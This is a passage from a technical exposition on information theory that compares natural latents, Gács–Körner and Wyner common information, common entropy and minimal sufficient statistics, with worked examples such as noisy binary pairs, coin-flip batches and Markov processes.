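2. The earlier bits of X2 reveal nothing about Ui, which is still a fair bit once we know them. The inequality for one pair therefore bounds each term by r² I(Λ;Ui|V1,…,Vi−1).
3. The earlier bits of X1 are at least as informative as their noisy copies, so I(Λ;Ui|V1,…,Vi−1) is at most I(Λ;Ui|U1,…,Ui−1). By the chain rule again, these last terms add up to I(Λ;X1).

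If Λ is a function of X1, then I(Λ;X1) is just H(Λ), and the inequality becomes

H(Λ|X2) ≥ (1 − (1 − 2p)²) H(Λ).

At p = 0.1, the observer who sees X2 misses at least 0.36 bits for every bit of entropy in the latent. If Alice wants a redundancy error below 0.1 bits, the latent must have less than 0.28 bits of entropy, however many pairs she observes. At p = 0.01, the minimum loss is about 0.04 bits per bit of entropy.

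At p = 0.1, X1 itself loses 0.469 bits per bit, so the inequality leaves room for a latent that loses proportionally less. A noisy latent can come close to the limit. Let Λ be a copy of U1 that flips with probability 0.4. It carries 0.0290 bits about X1 and 0.0185 bits about X2, a loss of 36.2 per cent. This proportion is smaller than X1's, but only because Λ carries very little information.

Jointly Gaussian variables behave similarly. In both cases, observers who see more independent copies of the pair have more to describe, but they don't agree any better per bit. The Gaussian error floors come up again in the discussion of the trade-off between mediation and redundancy.

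### Two batches of flips of one coin

More data does help in the case of Carol's coin, whose bias is unknown. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that her second batch of 1,000 flips determines the majority outcome of the first to within 0.058 bits. By a normal approximation, the two batches' majorities differ only about 1.8 per cent of the time.

Compared flip by flip, the two batches look worse than the noisy binary pairs. If every bias is equally likely, the first flip of one batch differs from the first flip of the other with probability 1/3, and the same holds for each later pair. If the 1,000 pairs were independent, Witsenhausen's bound would force any two balanced bits, one computed from each batch, to differ at least a third of the time.

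The bound does not apply, because all the pairs depend on the same bias. Each new flip gives more information about the bias, so the noise averages out. The correlation between the numbers of heads in two batches of n flips is n/(n + 2), which rises from 1/3 for single flips to 0.998 for batches of 1,000. Maximal correlation is at least this large, so it approaches 1 as the batches grow.

The remaining error comes from coins that are nearly fair. For large n, it is about 1.84/√n bits, which is about 0.006 bits for batches of 100,000 flips.

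More flips also let the observers agree on more. Suppose they divide the possible biases into ten equal bands, and each observer reports the band that contains the proportion of heads in their batch. The report has an entropy of 3.32 bits, and with a million flips in each batch, its redundancy error is about 0.014 bits. K is still zero, because any number of heads in one batch can occur with any number in the other.

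Close agreement is therefore possible despite noise, but only if the observables share a cause that many measurements can determine precisely, such as the bias of a coin or the temperature of a gas.

### Is there a largest approximate redund?

In the exact case, the component label G contains everything that any redund reveals about the observables. If some latent played the same role when errors are allowed, Alice could find one latent that included everything she was approximately guaranteed to share with Bob.

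In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a bounty of $500 for a proof that such a latent always exists. Their conjecture uses the stochastic version of redundancy. A latent Γ counts as an approximate redund if I(Γ;X1|X2) and I(Γ;X2|X1) are both at most ε. For any observables and any ε, the conjecture requires a *maximal redund* Ω with three properties:

- Ω is itself an approximate redund.
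- Ω contains nearly everything that any approximate redund Γ reveals about the observables, so I(Γ;X1,X2|Ω) is small.
- Ω is nearly a function of the observables, so H(Ω|X1,X2) is small.

The new errors should be at most a small constant multiple of ε, such as 2ε or 3ε, with the same constant for every distribution. When ε is zero, G has all three properties by the double Markov property. With errors allowed, the proof of that property no longer works, because a redund's distribution can change slightly at each line of the graph and the changes can add up along a path.

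Combining all the redunds into one latent Ω works when there are no errors, but the errors of approximate redunds can accumulate. A proposed counterexample uses many independent noisy pairs to make this happen. Each bit Ui is a redund with an error of h(p). To include all of these bits, Ω must carry a lot of information about every pair, so its own error should grow with n. The proposal left one step unproved, that Ω could not keep the shared information while discarding the noise.

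For latents that depend only on X1, the strong data-processing inequality fills this gap. Suppose the allowed multiple is 3 and p = 0.01, so each Ui has an error of 0.081 bits. Ω may leave at most 0.242 bits of uncertainty about each Ui, so it must carry at least 0.758 bits of information per pair. At least 3.96 per cent of this information is missing from X2, which gives Ω an error of at least 0.030 bits per pair. With nine pairs, the total error is at least 0.270 bits, which exceeds the permitted 0.242.

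An Ω that depends on both strings also fails once the strings are long enough. Because the pairs are independent, its errors on the whole strings are at least the sum of its errors on the separate pairs. If its error on a pair were zero, Ω would be independent of that pair, since the pair's graph is connected. An Ω that carries at least 0.758 bits about each Ui must therefore have some minimum positive error on every pair, and with enough pairs the total exceeds any fixed limit. For multiples larger than 3, the same argument works with a smaller p. The conjecture as stated is therefore false for any constant.

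A later entry for the bounty reaches the same conclusion with a different distribution. X1 is a string of n fair bits, and X2 is the same string except that, with probability ε, the whole string is erased. Each bit of X1 is a redund with error ε, but the full string has an error of nε. Omitting the string from Ω whenever it is erased could avoid this, but Ω would then reveal whether an erasure had happened. That can't be determined from X1, so it adds an error of h(ε) bits. At ε = 0.001, this is more than 11 times ε, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. To stay within a fixed multiple of ε, Ω must include much of the string in some fraction of the erasures, so its error grows in proportion to n. The entrant has asked Wentworth and Lorell to assess the argument.

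One suggested repair is to let the permitted error grow with the amount of shared information in the latent. The full string X1 would then qualify in both counterexamples, since its error per bit is no larger than a single bit's. Another suggestion is to restrict the conjecture to distributions with a sparse, hierarchical structure, which may be more typical of the physical world. Neither version of the conjecture has been proved yet.

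Where a good approximate natural latent exists, Alice does not need the conjecture, because that latent already determines every redund with small error. The counterexamples concern observables with no such latent, and in these, small errors on each part add up to a large error on the whole. With 100 noisy pairs at p = 0.01, any exact mediator that Bob uses determines each bit of X1 to within 0.081 bits. But if he uses X2, 8.1 bits of uncertainty remain about X1 as a whole, because about one bit in a hundred is wrong and X2 does not show which.

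## Wyner common information: the smallest full explanation

The measure that Wyner proposed in 1975 instead of K starts from mediators. Among the latents that explain all the dependence between X1 and X2, he looked for the one that carries the least information about them. The *Wyner common information* is

C(X1;X2) = min I(X1,X2;Λ), over all Λ such that I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

So if Bob's latent is an exact mediator, it carries at least C bits of information about the observables, whatever it is.

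Wyner's paper, whose first page Tan reproduces, begins with pairs of the form X1 = (X1′, V) and X2 = (X2′, V), where X1′, X2′ and V are independent. The entropy of V naturally measures what such a pair has in common, and Wyner wanted to extend this measure to pairs that do not split this way. The shared bit with private noise does split this way. Every exact mediator determines S, so it carries at least 1 bit about the observables. S itself carries exactly 1 bit, so C = 1.

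For any exact mediator, the chain rule gives

I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2).

The last term does not depend on the latent. Karakasis and Saad (2026) point out in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that minimizing the latent's information about the pair is therefore the same as minimizing the sum of its information about each observable.

### Two machines with a shared random string

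Wyner also proved that C is the number of shared random bits per draw that two machines need to imitate the pair without communicating. One machine prints a long sequence of X1 values and the other prints the matching sequence of X2 values. Both receive the same string of random bits before they start, and each can generate private random bits. They can imitate the pair as closely as we like if the shared string contains more than C bits per draw, but not if it contains fewer.

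Wyner measured how good the imitation was by dividing the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, by the number of draws. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, report that the answer is still C under the stricter test that omits the division, and also under total variation distance.

For the noisy binary pair, a simple scheme gives both machines one shared fair bit per draw. Each machine independently flips the bit with a small probability a and prints the result. If a is chosen correctly, the outputs have exactly the same joint distribution as the pair, but the scheme uses 1 bit per draw, which is more than C, 0.873 bits.

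Wyner's scheme saves the difference by using a list that both machines hold in advance. There are 2^1000 possible strings of 1,000 shared bits, but the list needs only somewhat more than 2^873 of them, chosen at random. The shared random bits select one string from the list, and each machine then adds its private flips. The flips spread each string over so many outputs that the listed strings together produce nearly the right distribution, even though most strings are missing from the list. Information theorists call this result the soft-covering lemma.

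Gács and Körner's observers face the reverse problem of extracting matching bits from the two sequences. They can extract zero bits per draw from the noisy binary pair, although two machines need 0.873 shared bits per draw to generate the same sequences. Wyner also interpreted C in terms of data compression, using the Gray–Wyner network.

### The noisy binary pair in full

Let Λ be a hidden fair bit, and let X1 and X2 be copies of it, each flipped independently with probability a. The copies are independent given Λ, so Λ is an exact mediator. They differ when exactly one of them flips, which has probability 2a(1 − a). Setting this equal to p gives

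a = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2.

For p = 0.1, a is about 0.053. The pair has an entropy of 1 + h(0.1) = 1.469 bits, and given Λ its entropy is 2h(a) = 0.596 bits. The hidden bit therefore carries

1 + h(p) − 2h(a) = 0.873 bits

about the observables, compared with the 1 bit that X1 carries when it serves as the mediator.

Wyner proved that no exact mediator does better. The power series that gave the strong data-processing inequality also gives a short proof:

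1. For each value of a mediator Λ, let X1 be 1 with probability (1 + s)/2 and X2 be 1 with probability (1 + t)/2. Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the average of their product is 1 − 2p = r. The bits are independent given Λ, so the average of st over the values of Λ is also r.
2. A value of Λ gives 1 − h((1 + s)/2) bits about X1. By the power series, this is f(s²), where f(u) = (u/2 + u²/12 + u³/30 + …)/ln 2. The function f is increasing and strictly convex.
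3. By convexity, the average of f(s²) + f(t²) is at least 2f(m), where m is the average of (s² + t²)/2.
4. Since (s² + t²)/2 is never less than st, m is at least r. So I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ) is at least 2f(r), which equals 2(1 − h(a)).

Subtracting I(X1;X2) = 1 − h(p) gives exactly the hidden bit's 1 + h(p) − 2h(a).

The proof also shows that the optimum is essentially unique for this pair. Equality holds at every step only if s and t are always equal and their square is always r. Each value of an optimal mediator must then make both bits lean towards 1, or both towards 0, by the same amount as the hidden bit does. Any optimal mediator is therefore the hidden bit, possibly with extra noise that is independent of the observables given the hidden bit.

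X1 and X2 together do not determine the hidden bit. If both are 0, the hidden bit is still 1 with probability 0.003, and if they differ, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average, 0.127 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit remain once both observables are known.

*On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) notes that explicit formulas for C exist for only a few kinds of pair, including the noisy binary pair and Gaussian pairs, which come up again in the discussion of the trade-off between mediation and redundancy errors.

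### Why K ≤ I ≤ C

In the noisy binary pair, K = 0, I = 0.531 and C = 0.873. The same order holds for every pair of observables.

The inequality K ≤ I follows from the mediation error of the common part G, which is I(X1;X2) − K and cannot be negative. For the inequality I ≤ C, the chain rule splits what an exact mediator carries about the observables in two ways:

I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X1;Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(X2;Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

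Adding the two expressions, and replacing I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ) with I(X1,X2;Λ) + I(X1;X2), gives

I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2).

The left side is the sum of the stochastic redundancy errors of Λ, which cannot be negative. Every exact mediator therefore carries at least I(X1;X2) bits about the observables, so C ≥ I.

Both gaps in the inequality are therefore minimum errors in the theory of natural latents. I − K is the smallest mediation error an exact redund can have, and C − I is the smallest total stochastic redundancy error an exact mediator can have. In the noisy binary pair, the best exact mediator has a total redundancy error of 0.342 bits, half from each observable.

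If either gap closes, so does the other, and this happens exactly when a natural latent exists:

- If an exact natural latent exists, then G is natural. It is therefore a mediator, and it carries H(G) = K bits about the observables. So C is at most K, and all three quantities are equal.
- If K = I, the mediation error of G is zero, so G is natural.
- If I = C, some exact mediator has no stochastic redundancy error. By the double Markov property, it carries at most K bits about the observables. So C is again at most K, all three quantities are equal, and G is natural.

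The last case requires that some mediator attains the minimum. This always holds when X1 and X2 take finitely many values, because it is enough to consider latents with at most as many values as there are combinations of values of X1 and X2.

Different papers credit the equality condition to different people. Yu and Tan credit Gács and Körner with the inequality K ≤ I and the condition for equality. They credit Ahlswede and Körner with the formula for K as the most information that any latent without stochastic redundancy error can carry about the observables. The last case relies on this formula. For the equality of all three quantities, Karakasis and Saad cite a remark in Wyner's paper that attributes the condition to M. Kaplan. In Kaplan's form, one can write X1 as (X1′, V) and X2 as (X2′, V), where X1′ and X2′ are independent given V. V is then the natural latent.

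C is never more than the entropy of either observable, since each observable is a mediator, but it can be many times larger than the mutual information. Suppose X1 is a fair bit, and X2 equals X1 with probability 0.1 and is otherwise blank. The mutual information is 0.1 bits, while C is h(0.9) = 0.469 bits, by a formula that Yu and Tan credit to Cuff. If X2 is blank 99 per cent of the time, C is 0.081 bits, about eight times the mutual information of 0.01 bits. The ratio grows without limit as the probability of a blank approaches 1.

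### Simple explanations are not guaranteed explanations

The simplest explanation of the observables can contain information that another explanation lacks, as the noisy binary pair shows. The hidden bit carries less information about the observables than any other exact mediator except noisy versions of itself. X1 is also an exact mediator, but it leaves h(a) = 0.298 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit. If Alice uses the hidden bit and Bob uses X1, his best guess of her latent is wrong 5.3 per cent of the time.

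A mediator can be smallest because it has the lowest score on some measure of size, or because it is a function of every other mediator. The post *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* uses entropy as the measure, calls the first kind *minimum* and the second *minimal*, and proves that the two coincide whenever a minimal mediator exists. In the exact case, let Y be minimal and Z be minimum. Z determines Y, so H(Y) is at most H(Z). Z has the least entropy of any mediator, so the two entropies are equal. H(Z|Y) is then also zero, so Y and Z differ only in the names of their values.

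The proviso that a minimal mediator exists is important. A latent that every exact mediator determines is a redund, so an exact minimal mediator is a natural latent. A pair of variables with finitely many values always has a least-entropy mediator but usually has no natural latent. If Alice searches for the simplest mediator, she will find the natural latent if there is one. Otherwise she will still find a mediator, but she can't tell from the search that Bob can do without it, so she has to check the redundancy errors separately.

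Alice and Bob could also agree to use the simplest explanation. This restricts Bob's choice, so it might let Alice be certain of more than K bits, but it can fail in two ways.

There may be several equally simple explanations. Suppose a dealer shuffles three cards numbered 1 to 3 and deals two of them, with X1 the number on the first and X2 the number on the second, so X1 and X2 always differ. The six possible deals are equally likely, so the pair has entropy log2 6 = 2.585 bits. Given any value of an exact mediator, every card still possible for X1 can occur with every card still possible for X2. No card can be possible for both, because then X1 and X2 could be equal. With only three cards, at most two deals remain possible, leaving at most 1 bit of uncertainty. Every exact mediator therefore carries at least 2.585 − 1 = 1.585 bits about the deal.

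X1 carries exactly this much information, and so does X2, so both are simplest explanations. Alice could choose X1 and Bob X2, and both would follow the rule perfectly. But someone who knows one card still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the other. K is zero here because the graph of possible deals is connected, so there is no nonconstant variable that Alice and Bob can both compute with certainty from their latents.

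This example shows that Wyner's optimum is not always unique. Every exact mediator corresponds to a factorization of the joint distribution into a weighted sum of tables, one for each value of the latent, with X1 and X2 independent in each table. Existing results about when such factorizations are unique do not settle whether Wyner's optimum is unique. Karakasis and Saad explain that those results compare only factorizations with the same number of terms, whereas Wyner's problem compares all of them. The factorization with the fewest terms also need not carry the least information.

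The other difficulty arises even when the optimum is unique. Suppose Alice and Bob use the same model, explaining the noisy binary pair by a hidden bit with a = 0.053. The observables don't fully determine this bit, so Alice's value can differ from Bob's. If their latents are independent given the observables, the two bits differ with probability 1/18, or 5.6 per cent, and each agent has 0.310 bits of uncertainty about the other's latent. If they had both used X1, a less economical explanation, their latents would have matched exactly.

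### Counting the latent's own entropy

C measures only the information a latent carries about the observables, which does not increase when an unrelated coin flip is added to a mediator. *Exact Common Information* (Kumar, Li and El Gamal, 2014) proposed an alternative called *common entropy*, the smallest H(Λ) of any exact mediator. The coin flip does increase H(Λ). Common entropy is at least C, because a latent cannot carry more information about the observables than its own entropy.

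Common entropy has an operational meaning close to Wyner's. Two machines must now produce a single draw of the pair with exactly the right distribution, and the length of their shared random string may vary from one run to the next. The shortest average length, which Kumar and colleagues call the *exact common information*, is at least the common entropy and less than one bit above it. The gap can arise because each code word has a whole number of bits.

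For the noisy binary pair with p = 0.1, their solution for two-valued observables gives a common entropy of h(4/9) = 0.991 bits. With probability 4/9, the latent that achieves this takes a value that makes both bits 1. Otherwise, each bit is independently 0 with probability 0.9. This mixture gives the outcome (1,1) a probability of 0.45 and each mismatch a probability of 0.05, as required. By symmetry, the latent with 0 and 1 swapped has the same entropy. Each of the two latents leaves 0.401 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the least-entropy mediator is not unique here, although the least-information mediator is.

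A further restriction allows only mediators that are functions of X1 and X2 together. In the noisy binary pair, the only such mediators are X1, X2 and finer divisions of the four outcomes, so the minimum entropy is 1 bit. The table compares the measures in bits.

| Distribution | K | I | C | Common entropy | Least entropy of a mediator that is a function of (X1, X2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit, private noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
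| 4-by-4 table | 0.811 | 1 | 1.311 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Noisy binary pair | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Three-card deal | 0 | 0.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |

The 4-by-4 table used to illustrate the Gács–Körner common part has a low block and a high block. Every exact mediator determines which block the outcome is in, which takes 0.811 bits. Only the low block, which has three equally likely outcomes, needs further explanation. The least-information mediator labels the outcome by its row or its column, and picks between the two labels at random when X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, which fits either. Within the block, this label carries 0.667 bits of information about the outcome. Always picking the same label in that case minimises the latent's entropy instead. The latent is then the row or the column, with 0.918 bits of entropy within the block. Alice's division by rows and Bob's by columns are therefore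 both least-entropy mediators of the table.

Explaining several draws at once can reduce the common entropy per draw. Kumar and colleagues show this with a distribution identical to the low block except for the names of the values. Two draws explained separately need 1.837 bits, but a joint latent with probabilities 4/9, 3/9, 1/9 and 1/9 needs only 1.753. They asked whether the common entropy per draw always falls to C as the sequences get longer. Yu and Tan (2018) showed in *On Exact and ∞-Rényi Common Informations* that it stays strictly above C for noisy binary pairs. Simulating these pairs perfectly therefore needs more shared randomness per draw than simulating them nearly perfectly, however long the sequences. Alice and Bob explain a single pair of observables, so the common entropy of one draw is more relevant to them.

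Common entropy also matches the deterministic theory of natural latents better than C does. Let the noise in a latent be H(Λ|X1,X2), the uncertainty about it that remains when both observables are known. For an exact mediator, the total stochastic redundancy error is I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2), which does not include the noise at all. Minimizing Wyner's quantity therefore minimizes this total exactly. The total deterministic error is

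H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2) = H(Λ) + H(Λ|X1,X2) − I(X1;X2).

H(Λ) includes the noise once, so this total includes it twice, once for each observable. Common entropy is therefore closer to the deterministic total than C is, but it gives the noise half as much weight. When the latent is a function of the observables, there is no noise and the two totals agree.

For the noisy binary pair, the difference affects which mediator looks best.

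| Mediator | Entropy | Information about the observables | Stochastic redundancy errors | Deterministic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit | 1 | 0.873 | 0.171, 0.171 | 0.298, 0.298 |
| Lopsided latent | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.208, 0.208 | 0.252, 0.252 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0.469 | 0, 0.469 |

The hidden bit has the smallest total error and the smallest worst error of the three under the stochastic measure. Under the deterministic measure, it has the largest total error, at 0.596 bits, compared with 0.503 for the lopsided latent and 0.469 for X1. The lopsided latent has the smallest worst error under the deterministic measure, and Wentworth and Lorell's bounds use the worst error.

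Finding a least-entropy mediator is much harder than finding G. Kumar and colleagues describe it as minimizing a concave function under a complicated constraint, and they expect it to be very difficult for observables with many values. Alice can skip this minimization when she tests for an exact natural latent, because G is the only candidate.

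## Minimal sufficient statistics: what one observation says about the other

A least-entropy mediator is hard to find because it can depend on both observables and contain noise of its own. The search becomes easy if the mediator must be a function of X1. A unique smallest solution then exists, called a minimal sufficient statistic.

### Sufficiency for a parameter

A statistic is any function of the data. It is *sufficient* for an unknown parameter if, given the statistic, the data have the same distribution whatever the parameter is. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias three times and gets two heads. The three possible orders are equally likely whatever the bias is, so the order gives no further information about it. The number of heads is therefore sufficient.

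The full sequence is also sufficient. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (2003) explains that adding any other statistic to a sufficient one gives another sufficient statistic, but that we want the smallest because the purpose of sufficiency is to reduce the data. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé gave a general way to construct a minimal sufficient statistic in *Completeness, Similar Regions and Unbiased Estimation* (1950). We treat two data sets as equivalent if the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every value of the parameter, and the statistic is the label of the equivalence class. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, a sequence of n flips with k heads has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). The ratio for two such sequences is the same for every θ exactly when they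 have the same number of heads, so the number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic.

### Sufficiency for another variable

The definition of sufficiency also works with X2 in place of the parameter. A statistic T = t(X1) is sufficient for X2 if X1 and X2 are independent given T. The same condition defines a mediator, so the sufficient statistics of X1 for X2 are exactly the mediators that are functions of X1.

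To find the smallest, we merge two values of X1 whenever they give the same distribution of X2. In a table of joint probabilities, this means merging rows that are multiples of one another. Let M1 be the label of the merged group. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* proves that M1 is the minimal sufficient statistic, and the argument is short:

1. M1 is a mediator. All the values of X1 in a group give the same distribution of X2, so once we know the group, the exact value of X1 adds nothing.
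2. M1 is minimal. If T is sufficient and two values of X1 have the same T, both give the distribution of X2 that T gives. They are therefore in the same group, so T determines M1.

M1 is also the smallest mediator that can be built from X1 and private noise. Suppose Λ is any such mediator, and the values x1 and λ can occur together. Λ is linked to X2 only through X1, so P(X2|x1,λ) = P(X2|x1). Because Λ is a mediator, P(X2|x1,λ) = P(X2|λ). Therefore P(X2|λ) = P(X2|x1), so λ determines which group x1 belongs to.

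The statistic splits the entropy of X1 into H(M1) and H(X1|M1), and the second part carries no information about X2 beyond what M1 provides. In the example of the shared bit with private noise, M1 is S, and each part is 1 bit. In data compression, suppose one encoder sees X1, another sees X2, and a receiver must reconstruct X2. According to *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, the first encoder must send at least H(M1) bits per draw for the second to send only H(X2|X1).

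Like the Gács–Körner common part, M1 is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities, but they make it too detailed rather than too coarse, because two rows that differ even slightly can't be merged. An example in the same paper has a fair bit X2 and an X1 with four nearly equally likely values, each of which shifts the probabilities of X2 slightly. If the shifts are all different, M1 distinguishes all four values of X1 and has an entropy of almost 2 bits. For shifts between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, the mutual information between X1 and X2 is only about 0.00003 bits.

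### The two-sided test

Similarly, let M2 be the minimal sufficient statistic of X2 for X1, which merges columns of the table instead of rows. An exact natural latent exists if and only if M1 and M2 determine each other.

Suppose first that a natural latent Λ exists. Λ is a mediator and a function of X1, so it is a sufficient statistic and determines M1. M1 is also a mediator and Λ is a redund, so M1 determines Λ. M1 and Λ therefore differ only in the names of their values. The same argument applies to M2, so M1 and M2 determine each other.

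For the converse, suppose M2 determines M1. Then M1 is a function of X2 as well as of X1, so it is a redund. Since it is also a mediator, it is a natural latent. This half of the proof needs only one direction of the test. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014) state the result in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* as K = I = C exactly when H(M1|M2) = 0, or equivalently when H(M2|M1) = 0.

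The table shows the test's results for five distributions, with entropies in bits. The "even block table" is the 4-by-4 table with the low block's probability spread evenly over its four cells.

| Distribution | H(X1) | H(M1) | H(M1\|M2) | Exact natural latent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit, private noise | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Even block table | 1.811 | 0.811 | 0 | Yes |
| Original 4-by-4 table | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | No |
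| Noisy binary pair | 1 | 1 | 0.469 | No |
| Three-card deal | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1 | No |

In the even block table, X1 = 1 and X1 = 2 give the same distribution of X2, and so do X1 = 3 and X1 = 4. M1 is therefore the block label, and by symmetry so is M2. In the original table, X1 = 1 and X1 = 2 give different distributions of X2, so M1 is Alice's division by rows and M2 is Bob's division by columns.

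In the noisy binary pair, X1 = 0 and X1 = 1 lead to different predictions about X2, so the two values cannot be merged and the minimal sufficient statistic M1 is X1 itself. Likewise, M2 is X2. The test fails because X1 and X2 differ 10 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues needed the test for a problem in cryptography. Two parties exchange messages to generate a random pair, with one receiving X1 and the other X2. Neither may learn more about the other's output than their own output reveals. If the pair has an exact natural latent, one party can draw the latent's value and announce it, and each can then draw their own output in private. The announcement reveals nothing extra, because each party's output determines the latent. Without an exact natural latent, the parties cannot generate the pair securely by messages alone.

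Merging also simplifies the calculation of K and C. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) and *Common Information and Secret Key Capacity* (2013) both prove that these quantities stay the same when M1 and M2 replace X1 and X2. For K, two values of X1 that give the same distribution of X2 are in the same component of the graph, so merging them leaves the components unchanged. For C, any mediator between X1 and X2 also mediates between M1 and M2. Conversely, we can turn a mediator between M1 and M2 into one between X1 and X2, because given M1 and M2, the remaining detail in X1 is independent of the remaining detail in X2.

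### Two batches of coin flips

Let X1 and X2 be Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias. The number of heads in the first batch, N1, is sufficient for the bias. It is also sufficient for X2, because the first batch gives information about the second only through the bias. Different values of N1 give different predictions about X2, so no two values can be merged. M1 is therefore N1, and M2 is the number of heads in the second batch, N2.

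By a normal approximation, the two counts are equal only about 2.8 per cent of the time, and knowing N2 leaves about 6.1 bits of uncertainty about N1. The batches therefore badly fail the test for an exact natural latent, even though they have about 3.9 bits of mutual information.

Coarser functions of the counts agree much better between batches, as the earlier result of 0.058 bits for the majority showed. But they are not sufficient, so they leave some of the dependence between the batches unexplained. The table gives approximate values in bits.

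| Function of the first batch | Entropy | Redundancy error from the second batch | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 9.97 | 6.09 | 0 |
| Proportion of heads, in ten equal bands | 3.32 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Majority | 1.00 | 0.058 | 2.94 |

Wentworth and Lorell give the bias of a die over two batches of 500 rolls as an intuitive example of an approximate natural latent. In the similar case of the coin, the bias mediates exactly, but no finite batch determines it because its exact value has infinitely many digits. Even its stochastic redundancy error stays at about half a bit for each batch, however large the batches are. This is because adding a second batch of the same size always narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of about √2, which is worth half a bit. More flips bring the estimates from the two batches closer in absolute terms, but they don't make this error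 small.

### What carries over to two agents

When X1 and X2 have finitely many values, Lehmann and Scheffé's construction always gives an M1, which is unique up to renaming its values. By contrast, most pairs have no exact natural latent, and the least-entropy mediator need not be unique.

The guarantee is possible because M1 only has to be minimal among mediators that can be made from X1, with or without private noise. In the noisy binary pair, M1 is X1, but X2 is also an exact mediator and does not determine X1. M1 is also not the mediator with the least entropy. Kumar and colleagues note that a noisy description can have lower entropy than the minimal sufficient statistic, and the lopsided latent, with 0.991 bits, is an example.

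Restricting the competitors also removes a difficulty with combining latents. A sufficient statistic stays sufficient when any function of X1 is added to it, but a mediator can stop mediating when a function of both observables is added, as S does when N1⊕N2 is added.

M1 is therefore useful to Alice if she knows how Bob forms his latent. If she knows that he makes it from X1 alone and that it is an exact mediator, then it must determine M1, so she can be certain of sharing H(M1) bits with him instead of K. In the noisy binary pair, this raises the guaranteed amount from zero to 1 bit. She can't be certain of sharing more, because Bob might use M1 itself.

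### Predicting the future and reconstructing the past

Forecasters are an example of agents who all build their latents from the same observable, the past. Let X1 be the entire past of a random process and X2 its entire future. In computational mechanics, a theory of the structure of such processes, a *causal state* is the set of all pasts that give the same distribution of futures. The causal states are the values of the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future. Despite the name, their definition uses only probabilities, not interventions.

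To reconstruct the past from the future, we would group futures instead, which gives the backward states, S−. In *Time's Barbed Arrow*, Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009) compare these with the forward states, S+, and prove that the mutual information between S+ and S− equals that between the past and the future. They call H(S+|S−) + H(S−|S+) the *crypticity* of the process. By the two-sided test, crypticity is zero exactly when the past and the future have an exact natural latent.

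*Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2009) analyzes three processes that produce zeros and ones. In one of them, the Even Process, every run of ones between two zeros has an even length. If the past ends with an odd number of ones, the future must begin with an odd number, and likewise for even numbers. The parity can therefore be determined from either the past or the future alone, which makes it an exact natural latent. Its entropy is 0.918 bits when a zero and a new pair of ones are equally likely after each zero or completed pair.

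The Golden Mean Process never produces two zeros in a row. When either symbol is equally likely to follow a one, its forward states also have an entropy of 0.918 bits. The process has the same statistics in both directions, so the forecaster and the historian use the same model, but their states need not correspond. The forward state is the last symbol of the past, and the backward state is the first symbol of the future. The three permitted pairs are equally likely, which gives the same distribution as the low block of the 4-by-4 table. The two states share only 0.252 bits of mutual information, and each leaves 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the other.

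In the Random Insertion Process, the two sets of states differ in size as well. With fair coins, the process repeatedly produces either two 1s, or a 0 followed by a random bit and a 1. The forecaster needs three states, with an entropy of 1.522 bits, and the historian needs four, with an entropy of 1.846 bits. The mutual information between the forecaster's and historian's states is 1.246 bits. The graph of states that can occur together has two components, one for the moments just before the final 1 of a group and one for all other moments. K is therefore 0.971 bits, and every exact explanation of the dependence between past and future must include this distinction.

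### The information bottleneck

The exact statistic is often too detailed to be useful, because it keeps two values of X1 separate even when their predictions about the other observation differ only slightly. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, justifies the approximate version by claiming that most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics. For observables with finitely many values, an exact minimal statistic does exist, but it is usually X1 itself and so compresses nothing.

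Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, instead look for a short code for X1 that keeps as much information about X2 as possible. The code T is a function of X1, possibly with private noise, and the method chooses it to minimise

I(X1;T) − β I(T;X2).

The first term penalises the code's size, and β sets the weight on each bit it preserves about X2. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) explains that a small β favours compression, and that both I(X1;T) and I(T;X2) rise as β increases. In the limit of large β, the optimal code keeps all the information in M1 about X2 and no unnecessary detail from X1. When X1 is a past and X2 a future, these codes therefore approximate the causal states, as *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) describes.

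The objective also has a direct meaning for natural latents. T has no link to X2 except through X1, so the chain rule gives

I(T;X1|X2) = I(T;X1) − I(T;X2) and I(X1;X2|T) = I(X1;X2) − I(T;X2).

Substituting these into the objective turns it into

I(T;X1|X2) + (β − 1) I(X1;X2|T),

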